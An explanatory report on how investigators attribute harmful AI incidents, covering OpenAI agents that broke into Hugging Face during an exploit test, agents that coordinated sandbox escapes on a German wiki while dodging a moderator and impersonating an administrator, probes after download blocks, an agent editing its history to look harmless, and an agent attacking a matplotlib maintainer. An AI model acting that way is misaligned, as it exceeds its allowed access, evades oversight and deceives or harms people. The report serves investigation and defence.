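# Attributing harmful AI incidents to developers, insiders, thieves and AI agents

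## The questions an investigation has to answer

Attributing a harmful AI incident means finding out who or what used an AI system to carry out the act, why it happened, and who is accountable for it. Investigators of computer break-ins have asked similar questions for decades. AI systems make these questions harder to answer because a program can now plan and carry out a harmful act that no person asked for, and to the victim that act can look the same as a deliberate attack.

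A model is a trained AI program, such as the one behind a chatbot. Its weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer, the company that trained it. An agent is a model with a goal and tools (such as a web browser or a password for some service) that chooses and takes a series of actions with little human direction. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that people set the goals and supply the means, and the agent decides how to get there. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task, and may be the developer, a customer or an outside tester. An insider is an employee or contractor who uses access granted by the developer for something the developer did not permit.

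Suppose that an unknown program enters a company's servers one night, copies some files and leaves. The company's staff find an unfamiliar network address, a log-in with a valid password, and commands that arrived faster than anyone could type them. They suspect an AI agent, and after some days they have a guess at which developer's model it used. Four explanations still fit:

- The developer ordered the intrusion, or its managers knew of it and let it go on.
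- An insider used the developer's model or systems for the intrusion without permission.
- An outsider did it, with a stolen copy of the weights, with stolen credentials or through an ordinary customer account.
- An agent did it without direction, in the course of a task that asked for nothing of the kind.

Recent cases illustrate the last two. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage against roughly thirty targets. Live Science reports that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending ran into blocks and then broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It also reached three other government systems. The espionage was deliberate, but according to the available accounts, nobody intended the Australian break-in.

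### Actor, cause and responsibility

Actor attribution is a finding about who or what carried out the act, and a causal explanation is a finding about why it happened. Responsibility is a judgement about who must answer for it, in law or otherwise. Investigators can be sure of the actor without having settled the cause or who is responsible.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) gives an example. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached real outside systems during hacking exercises whose prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model), partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were inside a simulation. In September, Anthropic looked again and concluded that this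 reasoning had been biased toward finding that they were in a simulation. The account of the cause had changed within weeks, but nobody ever doubted that Claude models had carried out the acts. Who should answer for the acts was a separate question, since Anthropic had trained the models, a partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

An incident will rarely have a single cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treats an incident as the end of a chain. The chain includes choices in the agent's training and design, the conditions in which the agent was working and, closest to the harm, errors in how the agent reads its situation or decides what to do. One of the paper's examples is a prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web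 page cause an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. Both the page and a design that let its text through unfiltered are causes. The person who planted the text, the developer who left out the filter and the operator who let the agent browse such pages might all bear some responsibility, but a correct causal account does not establish how much each of them bears.

Developers have an interest in how these findings come out because each can support disowning, the claim that an act done with a developer's model, systems or staff was not the developer's own. Even a true claim may not excuse the developer, because the law may hold a company liable for what its agent did without being asked.

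There is some evidence on how often the public never learns even whose system did the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents, with 4,743 attached reports, that were in the AI Incident Database on March 10, 2025. The database is public and draws mainly on news coverage. The paper relied on the database's own entries for each system's developer and deployer (roughly the operator), with light cleaning, such as counting "unknown-hacker" as unknown. In 9.4 percent of the incidents, or about 90, neither party was known. Deepfakes accounted for 80 percent of that group, typically fake images or voices spread anonymously.

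The figure of 9.4 percent is a poor guide to how hard attribution is. Richards and colleagues warn that the database over-represents what the press finds surprising and rests almost entirely on reports in English, so it does not represent AI harms in general. The developer is also "known" only in the sense that a report connected the company's system with the harm. The same company would be listed if an employee had misused the system or a thief had copied it. The study therefore counts cases that lack even a starting point, and does not measure how often investigators could choose among the four explanations once they had one.

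The database gives no support to the idea that identifying the actor leads to accountability. Incidents in which a single organisation was both developer and deployer made up almost 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with a recorded response. That comparison rests on just 48 incidents with responses, and many of those "responses" were reactions from victims, legislators and other bystanders.

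### From a trace to a human decision

Investigators who start from the victim's servers have to work backwards from the traces to a model, then to its developer, the account that ran it, the particular run, and finally a human decision, if there was one. Different parties hold the evidence for these links.

The victim holds the traces of the incident, such as network addresses, log-ins, files and commands. A trace that can link two sets of records is called an indicator. A network address often leads to a hosting firm that has its own records. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that a rented server can lead investigators to registration details and logs at the company that rents it out, whereas a hijacked computer may lead only to an owner who noticed nothing.

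Victims can get stuck at the next link. Chocron and colleagues explain that victims' own records don't identify the company hosting the model, the session or the account behind the agent. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an intrusion in July 2026 before it knew whose model was responsible. Once investigators know the model, they can usually name its developer easily, but that may not help much. If the weights are public or stolen, someone else can run the model and the developer will have no record of it. When a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI runs an open model for paying customers, that company has the logs instead of the developer.

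To identify the account, investigators need the model provider, the company whose servers ran the model. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider records the input and output text, time, session identifier and account for each call to the model. The provider does not see what the agent then did with the output on somebody else's machine, or any software that the operator placed between the agent and the model. Somebody therefore has to match the calls the provider recorded to the acts the victim saw. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, not a person, because a thief with a customer's password appears in the log as the customer.

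The transcript of a single run contains the agent's actions, their results and often the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers and operators hold these records. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive ones, such as the model's reasoning, because contributions are voluntary. Degioanni warned in Live Science against relying on an agent's own report of what it did. He would compare it with records that the agent cannot modify.

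A human decision can leave evidence in work orders, messages, approvals and people's memories. But an order may never be written down, and whoever gives it can pass the work to somebody else. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can obscure their part in an attack by delegating it to non-state groups. A developer could in principle do the same through a contractor, or could give an agent a broad goal and deliberately not ask how the agent pursues it.

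Outsiders can see less of this as agents move from cloud services to an operator's own machines, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety. It also concludes that many of the most informative records, such as a provider's internal logs, are closed to the public wherever the agent runs. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that an escaped agent will become harder to trace over time. Early on, investigators can connect it to the laboratory that built it, its training and the deployment that gave it room to act, but the connection weakens as the agent acquires its own servers. This prediction was untested when the paper was published in June 2026, because the researchers knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident.

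When an agent runs on the developer's own systems, the developer is one of the suspects and also controls the evidence about the account, the run and the decision. The victim may even depend on the developer to learn that something happened. Australia's government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the Medicare intrusion.

### Certainty comes in degrees

Rid and Buchanan wrote about hackers and states well before anyone deployed today's kind of AI agents, but their main argument still applies. They describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, whereas many people had treated it as a technical problem that an investigator either solves or fails to solve. At the technical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what the attacker must have known and prepared.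 At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why they did it. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic level. Files and logs can show how a program got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that investigators have to test against rival hypotheses, often with evidence from outside the computers.

Their example of such evidence comes from Moonlight Maze, a set of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They needed this wider material to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of such a finding depends on the skill and time available and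 on how careful the attacker was. Some common clues, such as working hours and a computer's language settings, are weak because an attacker can easily fake them, though investigators still use them as corroboration.

Investigators also can't reliably infer purpose from harm. In another of Rid and Buchanan's examples, a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. The inference may be even less reliable for AI agents, because an agent can do serious damage while pursuing a harmless task.

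The older scheme needs to separate "who" from "why". It puts both on the strategic level, which makes sense when the actor is a government or a criminal group whose interests help to identify it. But an agent, as Bollinger and colleagues note, has no ideology, no associates and no network of communications to map. Investigators may identify it from a provider's logs with near certainty and learn nothing from this about why it acted. They may, however, also have a transcript containing pages of the model's reasoning. Its value as evidence is uncertain, but ordinary intrusions seldom provide anything like it, since exploit code rarely reveals a motive.

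### Evidence for and against each explanation

For the imaginary break-in, the evidence would line up roughly as follows. No single entry would settle the case.

| Explanation | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ordered or tolerated it | A task on the developer's own systems that names the target; messages in which managers approve the act, or learn of it and let it continue | A task with a different and harmless aim; staff who stopped the run and warned the victim as soon as they knew |
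| An insider acted without permission | A staff or contractor log-in outside that person's assigned work; use of knowledge that few outsiders could have; attempts to delete internal logs | An approval that covers the run; signs that somebody else was using the log-in |
| An outsider used stolen weights, stolen credentials or a customer account | Attack instructions from a customer account; log-ins from unfamiliar machines; a copy of the model on servers outside the developer's control | A matching run in the developer's internal logs, with no sign of outside access; use of an unreleased model, with no sign that its weights had leaked |
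| An agent acted without direction | A transcript in which an ordinary task meets an obstacle and the agent turns to the intrusion with no human input in between; similar behaviour when investigators repeat the task | An instruction to attack in the task, or in something the agent read; human messages at the decisive steps |

Ruling out that the developer ordered the harm is the hardest step, because it rests largely on finding no evidence of an order. A log that shows a harmless task is good evidence about that run but weaker evidence about what managers wanted, especially if the developer chose which logs to hand over.

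Rid and Buchanan advise investigators never to rule out an insider at the outset, and to consider one more likely when the act required proprietary knowledge that is hard to get. This test is harder to apply to incidents involving AI systems, because an agent inside the developer's network may have found the same knowledge by itself.

Outsiders can also attack without stealing anything or having an account, by planting instructions where somebody else's agent will read them. Ezell and colleagues mention an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security testers extracted sensitive information through an email that the agent processed. Such an attack appears in the provider's log under an innocent operator's account, and on a quick reading the agent seems to have acted by itself. Investigators therefore need everything the agent read, including web pages that may have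 changed since.

Whether an act was undirected or tolerated by the developer depends on what people knew and when. Degioanni argues in Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left in its instructions, which outsiders find hard to tell from the agent's own decisions. A gap may be an honest oversight the first time. Suppose an agent breaks into a server on Monday, and a manager reads the alert on Tuesday but lets the run continue. If the agent breaks in again on Wednesday, the developer tolerated that intrusion, even though the first was undirected.

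## Tracing harmful activity to a developer

In 2026, investigators traced two large sets of AI agent activity to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in different ways. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents were behind the July intrusion by comparing private records with the company. In September, four researchers with no access to OpenAI's records linked the company to thousands of messages that agents had left on an old German website.

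### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before anyone had linked the incident to a developer. Staff had found an intruder in part of the infrastructure behind the company's live service, where it had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that let people and programs into a system). They concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, because the campaign involved many thousands of separate actions from a large number of short-lived sandboxes (isolated temporary computers).

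The investigators used a language model to turn a log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline, extract indicators, and separate real damage from decoy activity. They still didn't know which model had driven the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They did not name an operator, and they reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

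The log was much better evidence that agents were involved than of whose agents they were. Thousands of fast and varied actions are hard to explain without automation, but models from several developers could have produced them. Staff also thought the software around the model looked like a security research framework. They were nearly right, since the agents turned out to be taking a security test, but a criminal could use the same kind of software.

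Following the network connections would have led to the wrong people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the agents launched the attack from a sandbox on another company's infrastructure. The company was Modal, which rents out computing power. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that nobody had compromised Modal's platform and that a customer had left open an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code. An investigator who traced the attack to that sandbox would have found first Modal and then a customer whose only part in the attack was a careless setting. That customer was in the same position as the owner of Rid and Buchanan's hijacked computer, who noticed nothing.

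Hugging Face published a longer forensic report on July 27, by which time it could name OpenAI. The report covers roughly 17,600 recovered actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face explained that OpenAI had been running an internal test based on ExploitGym, a benchmark on which agents try to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The report also said that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating the test. Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own servers where OpenAI ran the test or who operated it, so this part of its report presumably relies on what OpenAI told it.

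The victim's list of clues was also incomplete at first. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding. If two companies compare lists this early and find nothing in common, they learn very little.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI gave its account in a technical report in August. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

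Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, an internal server from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run. They had investigated alerts from the same research environment on June 27 and July 5, before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. According to the company, nothing on July 19 suggested a connection to Hugging Face. The new alert came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection if those agents' activity had been less noticeable.

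The investigators then looked at where the agents had been storing data and found an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose credential had been publicly visible on the internet. From July 9 to July 13, agents had used the account to store credentials, responses from other services and programs for their attacks. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the account.

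Before July 20, Hugging Face did not have the records that would have identified the developer. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and later used them to reconstruct the intrusion almost step by step, but nobody had yet searched them for activity involving Hugging Face. This was partly because there were so many records. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as having "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) whose review would take months. A developer can hold conclusive evidence without knowing it, so its initial denial or silence is weak evidence of whether its systems were involved.

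### The three matches

On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials so that Hugging Face could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from a video about the incident, says OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible. OpenAI is more cautious in its report, which says the shared credentials meant that the two companies might be dealing with the same incident. According to the report, Hugging Face then said that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

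An indicator is strong if investigators would often find it when two sets of records describe the same event and rarely when they don't. The three matches differ considerably in strength.

How much the credentials prove depends on where they came from. On July 10, an OpenAI agent had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. If the two matching credentials were also publicly exposed, an unrelated attacker might have held them by coincidence. The match could also have linked Hugging Face's intrusion to the wrong OpenAI activity, because agents in a separate research workload had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 26. OpenAI has no evidence that this earlier use was connected with the July intrusion. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's systems would be far better evidence, because at first only the company and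 the intruder would have had it. OpenAI does not specify in its account of the match which kind the two were.

Even a stolen secret can be used by someone other than whoever stole it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who traced only the key would have mistaken them for the agents that originally obtained it.

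The storage account is stronger evidence of a single incident. Its credential was also public, so a stranger could have got in. But two unrelated intruders would have had to choose the same obscure account for the same purpose within the same few days, while both were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had also identified the account independently of Hugging Face, by analysing what its agents had stored there. However, the account could not show who the intruder was. If Hugging Face had pursued it alone, it would have reached another bystander, the user whose credential had leaked.

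Only the server's hostname (the name other computers use to find it) pointed to OpenAI. Anyone who knows a hostname can write it into a file or a request, but few outsiders should know the name of a server inside a developer's research environment, so this clue is harder to plant than the address of a public website. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the name, or whether a stranger would have recognised it as OpenAI's. The name was in a log of more than 17,000 events that included decoys, so it may have meant little to Hugging Face until OpenAI got in touch.

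The matches also corroborate one another less than three independent matches would. A human intruder who broke into OpenAI's research network and attacked Hugging Face from there could have produced all three by using the Artifactory server and the same storage account and credentials. The matches leave very little doubt that the attack passed through OpenAI's systems. To conclude that OpenAI's agents carried it out, investigators needed the records of the runs in which the agents took those steps.

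OpenAI has published an account based on such records. Its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells, did the rest. Hugging Face would have struggled to tell the two models apart on its own, because a GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that the research model had already used. Anyone who wants to know which model did what therefore has to rely on OpenAI.

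The two companies' timelines agree where they can be compared. Hugging Face's first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on July 9, which was the evening of July 8 in California. OpenAI dates its agents' first attempts to fetch test material from Hugging Face to July 8. This is mild support, since OpenAI published its report a month after Hugging Face's timeline and could have checked its dates against that timeline. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the agents' behaviour but left OpenAI's own investigation out of its scope. Its review therefore supports the finding that the agents did it, but METR didn't check how OpenAI made the connection or how quickly it could have done so.

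### The agents on the German wiki

In the other case, no developer had come forward when outsiders began looking. On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. Willison (2026) describes their search in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. After the Hugging Face attack, the four wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write to. Its list included early wikis, which any visitor can edit.

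The search led to DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes it as 25 years old and largely inactive. The inactivity helped the researchers because there was little ordinary traffic to separate from the agents' posts, and a sudden burst of machine-written English on such a quiet German site has few innocent explanations.

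Willison's summary of the report gives this sequence:

- On May 11, agents posted test links on a practice page for the wiki software.
- On May 24, they began leaving collections of links on DSEWiki.
- On June 2, a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them.
- From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits within a week.
- On June 19, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ".
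- On June 22, the activity fell to zero.
- On July 1 and 2, there was one more flurry of edits, on a different subject.

The agents exchanged about 18,000 messages in total, including answers to research questions and advice on getting around the restrictions on their web access. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the period at six weeks, and Fortune (2026) at roughly two months. The difference may come from whether one counts the test links in early May.

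It was easy to tell from these messages that agents had written the posts, but harder to tell whose agents they were, and the public clues varied in quality.

Ars Technica reports that the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used 3,700 different names. Neither fact proves much about their origin. Anyone can type "OpenAI" into a wiki, and a model from another developer may call itself an OpenAI model by mistake, since text written by ChatGPT is all over the internet. One agent can also use several names, so the number of names does not give the number of agents. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the German news agency dpa, some agents on DSEWiki posed as one of the wiki's administrators under an almost identical user name. The names are more useful for connecting posts, since an odd name that appears on two pages suggests a common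 source.

Willison quoted one message that advised other agents about a network filter that let traffic through to Microsoft's cloud storage. He took the filter to be OpenAI's, but many of Microsoft's cloud customers might configure a filter this way. Posts from a Microsoft cloud address are similarly hard to attribute, since only Microsoft's records could show which customer was using the address.

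The message may still be better evidence than an address. OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face describes a filter through which some of its research agents could read the web under central controls. The wiki messages date from May to early July, so whoever wrote them cannot have copied the description from that report. A broad resemblance between two filters is weak evidence, but an exact match between the unusual rule in the message and OpenAI's configuration files would be strong evidence. Only OpenAI, or someone else with access to those files, can check for one.

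CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI employees "repeatedly" visited the wiki after the agents began posting. Investigators normally recognise such visits by network address. Public registers list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, and an address in a company's own block identifies the source much more specifically than one in a shared cloud. An ordinary visit from a company's block is also hard to fake, because the website sends its reply to that address, and an impostor would need control of a machine on OpenAI's network to receive it.

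The visits are therefore good evidence that somebody at OpenAI took an interest in an obscure German wiki before the public had heard of it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had deployed the agents. Security staff might visit a site because they had found their own agents there, because a customer's account had triggered an alert, or because the site's moderator had complained.

Willison presumes that the activity ended on June 22 because OpenAI shut the agents down. That would fit, but agents also stop when they finish their task, when an operator runs out of money or when a filter starts blocking the site. The stop would be more informative if it came shortly after the visits. The flurry of July 1 and 2 is slight evidence against a complete shutdown, unless it came from another group of agents that OpenAI had not stopped. In the Hugging Face case, noze's account links the end of the activity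 to the victim's security team, which had cut off the intruder's access. Nobody outside OpenAI knew as much about why the wiki agents stopped.

### Could a customer have run them?

A reader of the wiki could see all of these clues even if a customer, rather than OpenAI, had run the agents. Suppose that a customer pays for access to OpenAI's models and sets thousands of agents to work on a research project. The agents call themselves OpenAI agents because they run on an OpenAI model. They discover the wiki and fill it with messages. OpenAI's abuse team notices, visits the site several times to investigate, and closes the customer's account, which suddenly stops the posts.

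The agents' task makes it unlikely that an ordinary commercial customer was running them. According to dpa, the researchers used the messages to reconstruct a task with several rounds of web research. The time allowed fell drastically from the second round on, and some agents received questions that others had already answered. This looks like a training or testing exercise, since a customer who wanted the answers would have little reason to pay for the same question repeatedly or to shorten the time. However, universities, evaluation companies and rival developers also test OpenAI's models, so the agents could still have belonged to an outside tester.

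Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's and that company officials had known of the incident for weeks, according to Willison's quotations from its September 4 story. People inside a company can know directly what outsiders have to infer from network addresses, though anonymous sources can be wrong or have their own motives. In this case, the sources' account and the researchers' analysis supported each other. The Moonlight Maze investigators had also needed human sources.

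On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. This makes it very hard to maintain that a customer was responsible, since OpenAI would have had every reason to mention one. dpa notes that OpenAI confirmed only where the activity came from and did not comment on details such as the impersonated administrator. Reuters had also reported that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied to Reuters that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation.

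The outsiders had therefore made a strong case for OpenAI's involvement, but the public clues alone did not rule out a customer or an outside tester. Only information from people with inside knowledge, and then from the company itself, removed most of that doubt.

### More sites and fewer certainties

After the researchers published their data, other people used it to look for more agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and recurring phrases. He was sharing new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts,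 many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not traced most of the sites to any company.

This method is good at finding candidates but poor at identifying a developer. Two agents may use similar names because they belong to the same run, because they run on the same model for different operators, or because one has read the other's posts. The German wiki was public, so any agent that browsed it could have picked up its vocabulary. Searching for known phrases also favours finds that resemble the first one, so the results can't show whether other developers' agents were doing something similar in a different style.

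Other investigators reached firmer conclusions. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Reuters based this on six independent investigations and on data it had reviewed itself. The six investigations carry less weight if several of them started from the same published posts, but Reuters's review of the underlying data is a real check. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, OpenAI replied that its review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". In that reply, OpenAI addressed severity but neither accepted nor disputed that the agents on the additional sites were its own.

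Fortune reports that the researchers believed the agents on twelve further sites belonged to a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. These agents had permission to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers first had to escape from a closed environment. This is a sensible way to separate runs, because an agent that already has web access doesn't need to break out to get it, but it doesn't show who launched them. One developer can run both kinds of workload. According to OpenAI's own report, some of its research workloads had web access in May while others did not.

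Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, studied records from another public source, urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses submitted by users and keeps the results. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of its report, Transluce found three sets of probes between May 25 and June 21 in which agents on ordinary data-gathering tasks looked for security flaws in the sites they were trying to read. The targets were a university's digital library, the public statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the probes succeeded. In the Australian case, an agent started probing minutes after the site blocked a download, then fetched the same public file from another of the institute's servers.

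Transluce connected two of the three sets with OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. A shared target might be Data USA, since one of the wiki pages that agents tried to save from the moderator had "DataUSA" in its name. This would be weak evidence on its own, because Data USA is open to everybody and many agents probably consult it. Coincidence becomes less plausible if agents on both sites look for the same unusual figures in the same week and react to a refusal in the same way. Even then, the records only tie the probes to a group of agents. The group's link to OpenAI rests on other evidence, such as the company's acknowledgement of the wiki posts, and if that link were wrong, the attribution of the probes to OpenAI would be unsupported.

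Lemieux and Abouzeid's ratings reflect this. They have high confidence that an autonomous agent carried out some of the probes and medium confidence for the rest. For the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim and the developer had both published their findings, they have high confidence throughout in their identification of the actor. Transluce found the same pattern of behaviour as early as March 6, and possibly in November 2025. Earlier traces are harder to attribute by comparison because there is less known activity from the same period.

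Website operators who keep good logs can trace activity better than outsiders can. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this and OpenAI did not report it. An operator with such logs has a record of every request, including those that leave no visible post, and can ask the developer about particular times and addresses. But it cannot see the agent run that produced a request, which was also Hugging Face's problem before July 20.

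### How somebody could frame a developer

The public accounts of these cases do not suggest that anyone was trying to frame OpenAI. But a government, competitor or criminal might want a harmful act to look like the work of a particular developer's runaway agents, and much of the evidence described above would be easy to plant.

| Clue | What an impostor would need | What could expose the deception |
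|---|---|---|
| Names and phrases in posts | The ability to copy text | Posts dated after the originals became public |
| An address in a shared cloud | An account with the cloud company | The cloud company's customer records |
| A credential exposed on the internet | A search of public sites | Signs that several unrelated parties used it |
| The name of a developer's internal server | Knowledge of the name | No trace of the connection on the server itself |
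| A secret taken during the intrusion | A part in the intrusion, or a copy from someone who had one | No copy of the secret in the developer's files or runs |
| A visit from the developer's own network | Control of a machine on that network | The developer's records of who used the machine |
| A matching run in the developer's logs | The ability to alter those logs | Differences from copies that outsiders hold |

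Imitating the wiki agents has become much easier since September. The researchers published their data, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone can search or download. Anyone who wants to fake an "OpenAI agent" on another website now has thousands of genuine examples to copy. Investigators should therefore give more weight to posts from before September 4, if someone other than the poster recorded the date. A wiki's own edit history may be enough, unless the impostor controls the wiki.

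An attacker could make a more convincing forgery by opening a customer account, running the developer's real model and telling it to describe itself as part of an internal test. The writing style would be authentic, and tests that identify a model from its output would correctly point to the developer's model. The developer's log would show that the output came from a customer account, but the public might not believe a log that the developer produced in its own defence.

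Agents can also create false clues without anybody wanting to frame a developer. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent that uses a bystander's account or server also misdirects investigators. The Modal customer and the owner of the Organization 1 account both risked being suspected in July, although neither had done anything to Hugging Face.

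The clues hardest to plant are unpublished secrets that two parties turn out to hold independently. On July 20, for example, OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files before Hugging Face told it which ones the intruder had taken. If Hugging Face had published the list on July 16, a match would have been less convincing, because anyone could then have placed the credentials where OpenAI would find them.

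Companies could make this comparison stricter by each giving a third party a sealed list before they talk. The third party would report only the entries that appear on both lists, so neither company could adjust its records to fit the other's. A match would be hard to explain away. But a developer with something to hide could still leave entries off its list, so the absence of a match would clear it only if someone else had checked that the list was complete.

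## Tracing an agent to the account that runs it

Thousands of customers can run agents on the same model at once, so an investigator who has identified the model still has to find the account running the agent. The public clues about the German wiki did not identify the account. The victim sees what an agent does and the model provider sees its calls to the model, but neither sees both. Tools that recognise a model by its writing don't help find the account. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output) shows at best which model wrote a text.

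Investigators can still identify the account, though slowly, by combining platform records, server logs and payment trails with court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident. They worry that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

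In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened* (2026) that nobody claimed the agent in the following days and that he had no way to trace it.

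The agent worked in public, on its own blog and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With help from a reader, Shambaugh assembled a record of its GitHub activity. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have needed to sleep. It is little evidence of who gave the software its instructions, since the operator could have sent it a message at any time in those 59 hours.

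Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A hoaxer could send him a key but couldn't post it from the account. The test proves that the claimant controls the account at that moment. It doesn't reveal the claimant's name, and someone who had taken over the account would also pass.

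The operator came forward anonymously and showed control of the agent's blog by publishing a post there. They had set up the agent as what they called a social experiment, using OpenClaw, a program for running agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw all of the agent's activity. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and that they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words.

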